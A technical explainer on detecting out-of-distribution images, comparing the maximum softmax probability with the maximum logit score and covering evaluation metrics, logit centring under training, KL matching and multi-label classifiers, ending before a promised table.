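# Maximum-Logit Scores and the Information Lost in Softmax Normalization

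## Logits, softmax confidence and the task of recognising unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Most current classifiers are neural networks. In the last step, the network usually computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Engineers would like to use these probabilities to detect pictures that belong to none of the classes, such as a selfie uploaded to a program that recognises dishes. This works to some extent, but softmax discards some of the information in the logits, and many detectors of unfamiliar inputs now use the largest logit instead.

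### From an image to a prediction

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and give it a photograph of a cat. The layers of the network convert the pixels, stage by stage, into a list of numbers h, the feature vector, which is the output of the last hidden layer. In a real network h often has hundreds or thousands of entries. Suppose it has two, h = (3, 1). The final layer holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k for each class k, and computes the logit

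z_k = w_k·h + b_k,

where the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. With w_cat = (1.5, 0.5), w_dog = (1, 0), w_truck = (−0.5, 0.5) and all constants zero, the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for truck. A logit has no fixed scale. It can be negative, and a 5 means little until one knows what values the network usually produces.

Softmax puts the logits on a common scale by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

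p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The three exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 0.4, so the probabilities are 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, which is also always the one with the largest logit.

Training uses labelled images and the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability assigned to the correct class y. The loss is zero when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. Training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images.

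### When no class on the list is right

If the same network is given an image of a kangaroo, the three probabilities still add up to one because softmax normalizes them, so no probability is left for "none of these". Training did not prepare the network for this case either, since every training image belonged to one of the three classes. The kangaroo violates the closed-world assumption, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes as the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

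The network seldom gives the kangaroo a probability of one third for each class, though in principle it could. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes this to the exponential function, which grows so fast that small additions to a logit change the probabilities a great deal. Adding 2 to the cat logit in the example above raises the cat's probability from 87.9% to 98.2%. An even split needs almost equal logits, and there is no particular reason for an arbitrary picture to produce them.

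Inputs like the training data are in-distribution, and inputs from other sources or from classes outside the classifier's list are out-of-distribution, or OOD. Yang and colleagues distinguish a change of meaning (a new class of object) from a change of appearance (a sketch of a cat instead of a photograph). In most applications the classifier should classify the sketch correctly, so research on OOD detection mostly concerns new classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) use a strict definition in *In or Out?*, under which an image is OOD only if it contains no object of any known class, even in the background.

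Few of the commonly used test sets meet that standard. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each common OOD test set for ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. In the sample from Places, a collection of scenes, 59.5% of the images with a clear verdict contained an ImageNet object. A detector that correctly accepts such an image is marked wrong, so published error rates on these test sets overstate the true ones.

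Open-set recognition is the task of classifying the known classes correctly while rejecting inputs that belong to none of them. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes two outputs: a probability distribution over the known classes, assuming the input belongs to one of them, and a separate score for whether it does. The usual test splits a single dataset, for example by training on six of the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and holding back the other four as unknowns. Work on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection more often takes the unfamiliar images from a different dataset, which can make them easier to tell from the known classes by style alone. Yang and colleagues still regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, tested in different ways.

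### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a single score, which is higher for more familiar inputs. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system uses the classifier's ordinary prediction. Otherwise, it rejects the input and, depending on the application, asks a person, steers a vehicle into a safe state, or gives no answer.

A common method sets the threshold without unfamiliar data. It scores familiar images that the network did not train on and places the threshold so that 95% of them pass. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate this with two ImageNet classifiers, using the largest softmax probability as the score. The threshold is 38% for both networks, so an image can count as familiar even when its top class has well under half the probability. One of their pictures shows a flying fox with oranges in the background. ImageNet has a class for oranges but none for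 flying foxes. The weaker network labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, but with a probability below the threshold, so the detector rejected this wrong answer. The stronger network recognised the oranges with a probability above the threshold, so the picture passed as familiar.

The score in that illustration is the largest p_k, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". MSP needs no retraining and no extra computation, since the classifier already produces the number. The hope is that a network trained to be confident about cats, dogs and trucks will be less confident about a kangaroo. Ten years later, *VOLTA* (2026) still describes MSP as the simplest and most widely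 used baseline.

### Confidence on inputs the network has never seen

A classifier can assign high softmax confidence to unfamiliar inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91% and typed letters an average of 92%. They concluded that the probability is a poor measure of confidence in itself but is still useful for ranking inputs, because familiar ones tend to score even higher.

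*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's top softmax probability towards 100%. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input multiplied by an ever larger factor α eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the top logit and the others grow in proportion to α, so the top probability approaches 100%.

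Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to real images, because pixel values have a limited range and so the images cannot be scaled up indefinitely. They still tested scaling on a CIFAR-10 network, and multiplying random noise by a median factor of 8.1 was enough to reach 99.9% confidence. When they then forced the pixels back into the valid range, 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%.

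### Measuring a detector

Averages of confidence do not show how well a score separates the two groups. Suppose a detector has scored ten inputs, five familiar and five unfamiliar:

| Score | Input |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | familiar |
| 0.97 | familiar |
| 0.95 | unfamiliar |
| 0.93 | familiar |
| 0.88 | familiar |
| 0.72 | unfamiliar |
| 0.60 | familiar |
| 0.55 | unfamiliar |
| 0.41 | unfamiliar |
| 0.35 | unfamiliar |

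AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counted as half. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs accepted against the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The five familiar and five unfamiliar inputs here form 25 pairs. The top two familiar inputs each score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, the next two each score higher than four, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than three. The familiar input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing gives 50%.

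FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. With only five familiar inputs, accepting four would be 80%, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept all five. That threshold also accepts two of the five unfamiliar inputs, which score 0.95 and 0.72, so FPR95 is 40%.

Papers also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of familiar inputs that the detector accepts, and precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar. At the threshold of 0.60, precision is five out of seven, or 71%. If unfamiliar inputs were ten times as common, with the same spread of scores, the detector would accept twenty of them and precision would drop to 20%, while AUROC and FPR95 would not change. An AUPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.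 It also depends on which group is treated as the positive class, the group the detector is supposed to find.

The same choice can change FPR95. Some papers, mainly on finding unknown objects in segmented scenes, treat the anomaly as positive. FPR95 is then the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalies. In the example, the detector must flag everything at 0.95 or below to catch all five anomalies. That includes three familiar inputs, so the same scores now give an FPR95 of 60%. AUROC stays at 84% either way. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) defines FPR95 as a false-alarm rate. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues complain in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) that papers cite one another while switching between the two versions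 without explanation. Even the label "positive" can mislead, since *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls the unfamiliar inputs positive but sets the threshold by the familiar ones.

### Probability or raw logit

Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and used the MSP baseline to separate the CIFAR-10 test images from several kinds of unfamiliar image. The network's mean confidence on the test images was 94.9%. FPR95 here is the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

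| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80.0% | 85.0% | 78.3% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 76.4% | 85.6% | 71.5% |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 73.8% | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 82.7% | 81.8% |

Despite the AUROC of 85%, a threshold that rejected one familiar image in twenty still let through more than three quarters of the house numbers. Hendrycks and Gimpel had obtained better figures with a different network, including an AUROC of 95% for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes. But they also found that the score barely worked for a program that labels parts of speech. The program was trained on newspaper text, and its score separated newspaper words from words in blogs with an AUROC of only 61%. This was a hard case because the blogs were close in style to the newspapers.

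Part of the trouble is that softmax confidence scores crowd together near 1. In *ADS-C* (2026), a study of how to protect classifiers from copying, the median top probability on CIFAR-10 was above 0.99999. At that level, further evidence for the class can change only the later decimals of the probability, while the logits have no upper limit.

Low probabilities are also ambiguous. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP for detecting both unfamiliar inputs and mistakes on familiar ones, but a low score can indicate one without the other. If a dog's breed is hard to determine from a photograph, a classifier may divide the probability among several similar breeds. That is a good reason to expect a mistake, but not to call the dog unfamiliar. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reprints a stronger claim, made by van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2020, that softmax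 reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from ambiguity in the data.

Hendrycks and colleagues met this problem on ImageNet, which has many near-identical classes, and proposed skipping softmax and scoring each image by its largest logit, max_k z_k. They named the score MaxLogit; Vaze and colleagues call it the maximum logit score. The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit both remain in use, and *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for driving scenes, lists both as baselines. For any image, a network's two scores come from the same class, but they can rank two images in opposite orders, so the question is which score better indicates familiarity.

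## What the softmax function discards and what it keeps

A short calculation connects the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the maximum logit. Taking the natural logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p_k = z_k − L, where L = log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The log-sum-exp L is the same for every class. For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3 and −1, L is 5.129, so the log-probabilities are −0.129, −2.129 and −6.129.

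Adding a constant c to every logit also adds c to L, so c cancels when L is subtracted and the probabilities don't change. The full list of probabilities lacks only one number per input, L, because each logit can be recovered as log p_k + L. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) describes this number as an extra degree of freedom in the logits and treats it as the logarithm of an unnormalized probability density over inputs, so that a classifier also models which inputs are likely.

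For the top class, the formula becomes

MaxLogit = log MSP + L.

Many papers on unfamiliar inputs use L as a score, under the name "energy", which is −L at temperature 1. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) and *ETran* (2023) both argue from this identity that MSP is a poor score. Familiar inputs tend to have both a larger top logit and a larger L, so subtracting one from the other cancels much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In an example from the 2020 paper, a familiar image has an MSP of 1.0 and an L of 11.19, while an unfamiliar image of a house number has an MSP of 0.99 and an L of 7.11. The largest logits must then be about 11.2 and 7.1, so L accounts for almost all of the difference between them.

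The sum inside the logarithm in L is at least exp(z_max) and at most K times that, where K is the number of classes, so L lies between z_max and z_max + log K. Since log MSP equals z_max − L, it lies between −log K and 0, however large the logits become. With ten classes, that range is −2.3 to 0.

### Shift and scale

A common summary is that softmax throws away the magnitude of the logits. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write that it keeps their relative order "while discarding absolute magnitudes". That is true if "magnitude" means a shift, but not if it means scale. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, and multiplying every logit by the same number does not:

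| Logits | L | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 10.31 | 0.731 |
| 3, 2, −7 | 3.31 | 0.731 |
| 5, 4.5, 0 | 5.48 | 0.620 |

The second row is the first row minus 7. The third is the first row divided by 2, which halves the gaps between the logits and so makes the prediction less confident.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, prove that multiplying all the logits by a factor greater than 1 never changes the predicted class and never lowers its probability. The probability rises unless all the logits are equal, because every gap below the top logit widens. If one logit is strictly the largest, its probability approaches 1 as the factor grows and 1/K as the factor shrinks towards zero. Logits that keep growing during training therefore make a network overconfident. If familiar images had longer logit vectors than unfamiliar ones,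 pointing in the same directions, MSP would pick up the difference without L.

Liang and colleagues illustrate their point with two logit vectors for a three-class problem, (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have an MSP of 0.70. The paper wrongly describes the second as a much more confident prediction. Subtracting 0.419 from each of its entries gives about (0.560, −1.050, −0.916), which is nearly the first vector. The top logit exceeds the average of the other two by 1.540 in the first vector and 1.543 in the second. The paper later proposes this difference as its new score, so that score barely separates the two vectors either. The second vector is also shorter, with a Euclidean length of 1.27 against 1.50. Softmax has removed a shift of about 0.42 here, and whether such a shift is related to how familiar the input is depends on how the network produced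 it.

### Keeping only the largest probability

MSP holds much less information than the full list of probabilities. Softmax removes L, taking the maximum then drops the other K − 1 probabilities, and rounding can erase the differences between scores very close to 1. Dropping the other probabilities is a choice made after softmax, but it can reverse the ranking of two images by itself.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, two of which look almost the same. A familiar image of one of them gets a logit of 12 for both and 0 for the other 998. An unfamiliar image gets a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the other 999. The familiar image has an MSP of only 0.50, because the two similar classes split the probability, while the unfamiliar image has an MSP of 0.75. MaxLogit ranks the familiar image higher, with a score of 12 against 8.

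Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MaxLogit because of this dispersal of probability. An MSP of 0.50 is a sensible estimate of the chance that the familiar image's label is correct, but a misleading measure of how familiar the image is.

The MSP also depends on the number of classes. The unfamiliar image's 999 zero logits each add exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, while its top logit of 8 adds 2,981. In a ten-class network, the same top logit with nine zeros would give an MSP of 0.997. Hendrycks and colleagues note that unnormalized logits do not depend on the number of classes in this way. This is right for a fixed set of logits, but the largest of a thousand noisy logits will tend to be higher than the largest of ten, including for unfamiliar images.

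When classes are few and distinct, softmax disperses little probability among them, so MaxLogit has little to correct. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.08% for MSP and 90.22% for MaxLogit. The difference was more than ten points on some test sets for their large classifiers.

In the 1,000-class example, you can still tell which image is familiar from the full list of probabilities. The familiar image's 998 unlikely classes share 0.3% of the probability, while the unfamiliar image's 999 share 25%. Dividing all the logits by 2 before applying softmax even puts the top probabilities in the right order, with 0.22 for the familiar image and 0.05 for the unfamiliar one.

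The divisor is the temperature, T. When T is large, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T, and the top probability is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (z_max − z̄)/T),

where z̄ is the mean of the logits. A high temperature therefore makes softmax rank images by how far the top logit lies above the mean. Liang and colleagues say that temperatures above 1 make the loss of information worse, because they flatten the probabilities. The probabilities do move closer together, but their order is what a detector uses, and at high temperatures that order depends less on whether the top class has a close rival.

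MaxLogit also discards information, since it keeps only the largest of the K logits. If an image's largest logit is 12, its score is the same whether one class or two have that value.

### Scores very close to 1

If there is only one other class and its logit is g below the top logit, the top probability is 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which is about exp(−g) below 1. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the computed probability is exactly 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The logits (20, 0, 0) and (40, 0, 0) then have the same MSP, and no threshold can separate them. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 37. The log-probabilities of the other two classes avoid the problem because they are about −20 in the first case and −40 in the second, and a computer can store both accurately.

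AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so crowding near 1 does not affect them unless different scores round to the same value. A score of 0.9999 still ranks above 0.999. In the example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a threshold between 0.99 and 1.0 would separate the two images as well as a threshold on L. Wei and colleagues show a harder case from a CIFAR-10 network, in which a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a printed confidence of 1.0. The printed values are too coarse to show whether the two scores are exactly tied.

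The basis of the ranking changes near 1. The shortfall from 1 is roughly the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes, so the class with the second-highest logit contributes the most. Suppose a ten-class network gives a familiar image the logits 12, 7 and eight zeros, and an unfamiliar image 8 and nine zeros. The MSPs are 0.993 and 0.997, so the unfamiliar image ranks higher, because a gap of 5 to one class lowers the MSP more than a gap of 8 to nine classes. Better numerical precision would not help, since both scores are accurate.

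### Why the largest logit means anything

A serious objection to using MaxLogit is that training does not directly constrain L. The cross-entropy loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so adding the same constant to all of an image's logits does not change the loss. A score that includes L could therefore be measuring an arbitrary by-product of training.

A network in which MaxLogit fails is easy to build. The example classifier had the weight vectors (1.5, 0.5) for cat, (1, 0) for dog and (−0.5, 0.5) for truck. Subtracting the cat vector from all three leaves the probabilities for every image unchanged, so the new network has the same accuracy and loss on any dataset. But its cat logit is zero for every image, so any image it labels a cat has a MaxLogit of 0, whether the image shows a cat or a kangaroo.

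Cattelan and Silva (2023) make the same point more generally in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, noting that the logits might have any offset after training. They add that an offset common to all images is harmless because it moves every MaxLogit score by the same amount. An offset that varies between images, as in the altered cat network, is harmful.

The reply is that ordinary training does not normally end at such a network. For a training image with correct class y, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit z_k is p_k for a wrong class and p_k − 1 for the correct one. The gradient with respect to the weight vector w_k is that number multiplied by the feature vector h. Adding up the gradients over all the classes gives

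(Σ_k p_k − 1) · h = 0,

because the probabilities sum to one. For the cat photograph, the three multipliers are −0.121, 0.119 and 0.002. A step of gradient descent adds some multiple of h to the cat's weights and takes the same total away from the dog's and the truck's. The sum of the class weight vectors stays at its initial value, however long training lasts. The constants b_k obey the same rule. Momentum, which makes each step depend on a running total of past gradients, does not alter the result, since every gradient in that total sums to zero over the classes.

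The initial sum is usually small because networks normally start from small random weights, and the average of K independent random vectors is about √K times shorter than a typical vector. That is a factor of about 32 for 1,000 classes, but only about 3 for ten.

Weight decay then removes most of what is left. It shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, and the gradients don't restore the sum, so the sum decays exponentially. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this from the shift invariance of softmax, using an argument like the one that links symmetries to conservation laws in physics. To test it, they trained VGG-16, an image classifier, on the Tiny ImageNet dataset for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) and tracked the sums in its last layer. The measured curves matched the predicted ones almost perfectly. At a very high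 momentum setting of 0.99, the sums oscillated, as the theory predicts.

The decay can be fast under ordinary training settings. Wei and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs with momentum 0.9, weight decay 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold twice. By Kunin and colleagues' equations, these settings shrink the sum by a factor of about 20 million. Without momentum the factor would be only about five, so a network trained briefly or gently may keep a noticeable part of its initial offset.

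In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) report that in their own networks the weights for each feature sum to almost exactly zero across the classes. They attribute this to the same two causes, small initial weights and weight decay.

If the class weights and constants sum to zero, the mean logit z̄ is zero for every image, whatever its features. The mean of the log-probabilities is z̄ − L, so L cancels in the following difference:

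log p_max − (mean of all log p_k) = z_max − z̄.

The left-hand side uses only probabilities, and it is close to MaxLogit when z̄ is close to zero. In the 1,000-class example, the familiar image has a log p_max of −0.696 and a mean log-probability of −12.672. The difference is 11.976, and the true maximum logit is 12. For the unfamiliar image, the same calculation gives 7.992, and the true maximum logit is 8.

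In a network with centred logits, the full set of softmax probabilities still holds nearly everything that MaxLogit measures. The vectors (10, 9, 0) and (3, 2, −7) have the same probabilities and different maxima, but such a network could produce neither of them, only their shared centred form, (3.67, 2.67, −6.33). When MaxLogit outperforms MSP in such a network, the main reason must be that MSP discards all but the largest probability, not that softmax removes a constant from the logits.

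Using the probabilities this way requires accurate values for very unlikely classes. If an online service rounds its probabilities to three decimals, it returns zero for every unlikely class in both 1,000-class images, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

### Measured mean logits

Published measurements mostly agree with the derivation. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 public ImageNet classifiers to find the scores that best flag a classifier's mistakes. Their preferred score subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by a measure of their size and takes the largest. Most of the classifiers for which this score improved on MSP already had a mean logit of almost zero. Subtracting the mean barely changed the average result over all 84, but it helped considerably in a few networks whose means were not near zero. The mean logits were averaged over a whole test set, so positive and negative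 values could cancel. The measurements also cover only ImageNet images, so they don't show how the mean behaves on unfamiliar inputs.

Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on that question. For a ResNet-50, another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, they list the average largest logit and the average of the other nine, from which the mean of all ten follows:

| Images | Largest logit | Mean of all ten logits | Difference |
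|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 9.02 | 0.79 | 8.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.69 | 1.13 | 6.56 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.19 | 1.23 | 5.96 |
| Textures | 5.54 | 1.32 | 4.22 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.51 | 1.31 | 4.20 |

The mean logits are not zero here, and they are higher for the unfamiliar images, so in this network the shift slightly narrows the gap in MaxLogit between familiar and unfamiliar images. The largest logit averages 3.51 lower for house numbers than for familiar images. Subtracting the mean widens that difference to 4.02, so the familiarity signal in these averages remains after the shift is removed. How well each score separates individual images also depends on how widely the scores vary, which averages do not show.

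Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, can push the mean away from zero. It divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. The divisors differ between classes, so steps that would otherwise cancel no longer do. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) prove that plain gradient descent keeps the sum fixed, with or without momentum, and that Adam in general does not.

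Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured this drift in language models with 125 to 760 million parameters. A language model's "classes" are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and each has an output vector that serves as w_k. After training with standard Adam, the length of the mean output vector was 63% to 82% of the average length of the output vectors. When they changed Adam to use the same divisors for the whole vocabulary, the figure fell to between 1% and 3%. The drift is probably milder in most image classifiers, because Adam's divisors depend on how often each class occurs. Word frequencies differ by several orders of magnitude, whereas CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class.

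Some language-model developers set the shift deliberately, because logits that grow too large can destabilize training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the mean output vector from every output vector after each training step. This makes the mean logit zero for every input, so MaxLogit equals the difference of log-probabilities given above. An older method, z-loss, adds a penalty that is smallest when L is zero. As *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) points out, this penalty does not pull the logits themselves towards zero. If it made L zero for every input, familiar or unfamiliar, each logit would equal its log-probability, and MaxLogit would rank inputs exactly as MSP does.

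## Scoring whole images with the maximum logit

Like MSP, MaxLogit works with an ordinary trained classifier and needs no extra training.

### The procedure

The system runs the image through the network and reads the logits, which are the outputs of the last layer before softmax. The largest logit is the score, which the system compares with a threshold. Many code libraries return logits by default, but some saved models include softmax as a final layer, which the user has to remove.

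Engineers often run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time and memory, but this can make the score less precise. One common format, bfloat16, has only 128 values between 8 and 16, so many images would get the same score. The loss of precision is worse for MSP, because the same format rounds every probability above about 0.998 to 1. The last layer should therefore compute in 32-bit arithmetic. Converting its results to 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost digits.

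With 1,000 held-out familiar images, the usual 95% threshold is the 51st lowest score, so 950 images pass. The acceptance rate on future familiar images will typically differ from 95% by about 0.7 percentage points, because the threshold is estimated from a sample of only 1,000. Logits have no fixed scale, so a retrained copy of the same network needs a new threshold.

Dividing all logits by one temperature T, the same for every image, does not change how MaxLogit ranks images, because every score and the threshold are divided by the same number. Engineers often apply such a temperature after training to bring the softmax probabilities closer to the classifier's real accuracy. This can change how MSP ranks images, as in the 1,000-class example above, where a temperature of 2 reversed the order of the two images. The result of comparing MSP with MaxLogit can therefore depend on the temperature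 used for MSP, which is usually 1.

### When a system returns only probabilities

Some online classifiers return probabilities but not logits. A user who has all the softmax probabilities, unrounded, can still calculate z_max − z̄, the substitute for MaxLogit derived earlier.

Many services return only the top five classes. The differences between those five logits can still be recovered, since log p_1 − log p_2 = z_1 − z_2, but their height above the remaining logits cannot. A user who knows the total number of classes can find a lower bound on z_max − z̄ by spreading the leftover probability evenly over the missing classes and computing the same difference as before. This is a lower bound because the mean logarithm of a set of probabilities with a fixed sum is highest when they are all equal. If the service returns only the top probability and the number of classes, the same method always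 ranks images in the same order as MSP.

### ImageNet and Places365

Hendrycks and colleagues tested MaxLogit on two ResNet-50 networks, one for ImageNet and one for Places365, a dataset with 365 types of scene. The unfamiliar images included two kinds of random noise, as well as computer-generated blobs, close-ups of textures, and photographs of scenes. For the Places365 network, the scene photographs came from Places69, a set of scene types not in Places365. The researchers did not tune the detectors on any of these images.

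Their main results table leaves out the blobs for ImageNet and prints the blobs' MaxLogit AUROC of 79% in the row for Rademacher noise, in which every pixel value is either −1 or 1. The appendix has the complete figures. The last column below shows results for KL matching, another of their methods.

| Network | Unfamiliar images | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 98 |
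| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| | Blobs | 80 | 79 | 99 |
| | Textures | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| | Scenes (LSUN) | 75 | 77 | 79 |
| | Scenes (Places365) | 79 | 83 | 79 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 93 | 96 | 93 |
| | Rademacher noise | 89 | 93 | 100 |
| | Blobs | 72 | 98 | 93 |
| | Textures | 65 | 79 | 79 |
| | Other scenes (Places69) | 61 | 64 | 65 |

On ImageNet, the paper gives a mean AUROC of 85.2% for MSP and 87.2% for MaxLogit, a gain of 2 points. But the six MSP values average 83.8%, and rounding can't explain the difference, so the gain was probably about 3.5 points. The mean rose from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, but by only 0.14 points on CIFAR-10.

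Much of the average improvement on Places365 comes from artificial images, with blobs alone accounting for just over half. On new types of scene, which a scene classifier is far more likely to encounter, MaxLogit added three points but still reached only 64%. FPR95, a false-alarm rate in this paper, rose from 88% to 89% on those scenes. With the ImageNet network, MaxLogit also did slightly worse than MSP on blobs, where FPR95 rose from 26% to 32%. The ImageNet results on Places photographs are hard to interpret because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of those photographs contain ImageNet objects.

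Hendrycks and colleagues developed KL matching to check their explanation of why MSP fails, namely that probability disperses among similar classes. For each class k, they average the softmax probabilities of all validation images that the network assigns to that class. This average, d_k, is a template of what a typical prediction of class k looks like. The method compares a new image's probabilities p with every template and takes the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence,

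min_k Σ_j p_j log(p_j / d_kj),

as the anomaly score, so higher means less familiar. The templates need no labels.

Suppose a classifier for huskies, malamutes and trucks has the templates (0.55, 0.43, 0.02), (0.43, 0.55, 0.02) and (0.01, 0.01, 0.98). Two images both have an MSP of 0.50. The first, with the probabilities (0.50, 0.48, 0.02), gets an anomaly score of 0.005 because the classifier often splits probability between the two breeds. The second, with (0.50, 0.02, 0.48), gets 1.42 because a split between husky and truck is unusual.

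KL matching had a higher mean AUROC than MaxLogit on ImageNet, 88.7% against 87.2%, and the same mean on Places365. It uses only softmax probabilities, so it could not use L. This is good evidence that much of MSP's weakness comes from dropping all but the largest probability. Hendrycks and colleagues still preferred MaxLogit because it performs about as well and needs no validation images to build templates. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), Basart, a coauthor of the paper, calls KL matching the typicality score and reports that it improved on MSP in every task except segmentation.

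MaxLogit can also be combined with ODIN, an older detector that applies a temperature and slightly alters the pixels of each image before scoring it. This combination raised MaxLogit's mean AUROC to 88.8% on ImageNet and 86.5% on Places365. The improvement must come from the altered pixels, since a temperature alone cannot change MaxLogit's ranking.

### Images with several labels

A photograph can show a person, a dog and a chair at once. Multi-label classifiers handle this by giving each class its own yes-or-no probability through the sigmoid function,

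σ(z_k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)).

These probabilities need not add up to one, so they can all be low when an image contains none of the known classes. Training uses a separate loss for each class, and the gradient for the logit z_k is σ(z_k) − y_k, where y_k is 1 if the class is present and 0 if not. Adding a constant to all the logits changes this loss, so the objection that training leaves their shift free does not apply to multi-label networks.

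Hendrycks and colleagues trained ResNet-101 networks on two multi-label datasets, PASCAL VOC and COCO. They drew the unfamiliar images from 20 classes in ImageNet-22K, including dolphins, octopuses, sunflowers and croissants. They also avoided classes from ImageNet-1K, because the networks had already trained on it.

| Score | AUROC, PASCAL VOC | AUROC, COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 90.9% | 90.3% |
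| Local outlier factor | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Average logit | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| Isolation forest | 46.3% | 41.4% |

The average logit does little better than guessing. Most classes are absent from any given image, so the average mainly reflects how low the network scores those absent classes. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours.

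The isolation forest result is odder, because the largest logit reached 90.9% as a simple score but fell below chance after passing through the forest. Basart explains that the reported figures use only the largest logit because the forest worked better on it than on the whole logit vector. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and treats values that are isolated after few splits as anomalies. It probably did badly here because it flags unusually high values as well as unusually low ones, although a very high top logit suggests that the image is familiar.

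Applying softmax to the COCO network's logits and using MSP lowered AUROC by 19.6 points, to about 71%. Softmax makes the classes compete, which is wrong for images with several objects. For example, in a COCO network with 80 classes, a familiar image with three known objects might have three logits of 6 and 77 of −8. Softmax would give each object a probability of 0.33, so the MSP would be 0.33. An unfamiliar image with one logit of −2 and 79 of −8 would have a higher MSP, 0.84. The sigmoid probabilities are 0.998 for each object in the familiar image and at most 0.12 in the unfamiliar one.

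A multi-label system normally outputs sigmoid probabilities. The largest probability ranks images in the same order as the largest logit, because the sigmoid always increases with its input, though rounding near 0 or 1 can create ties. A user can also recover each logit from its probability as z_k = log(p_k / (1 − p_k)). The COCO result is therefore a reason to avoid softmax in multi-label problems, but not to avoid the sigmoid probabilities that the network was trained to produce.

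### Better scores and better training

In open-set recognition, Vaze and colleagues combined MaxLogit with much better training and raised average AUROC across six benchmarks by 15.6 points over the standard baseline. Each result is an average over five ways of choosing the unknown classes. The CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 benchmarks take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. The table separates the effect of the training from that of the score, since its last two columns use the same improved training.

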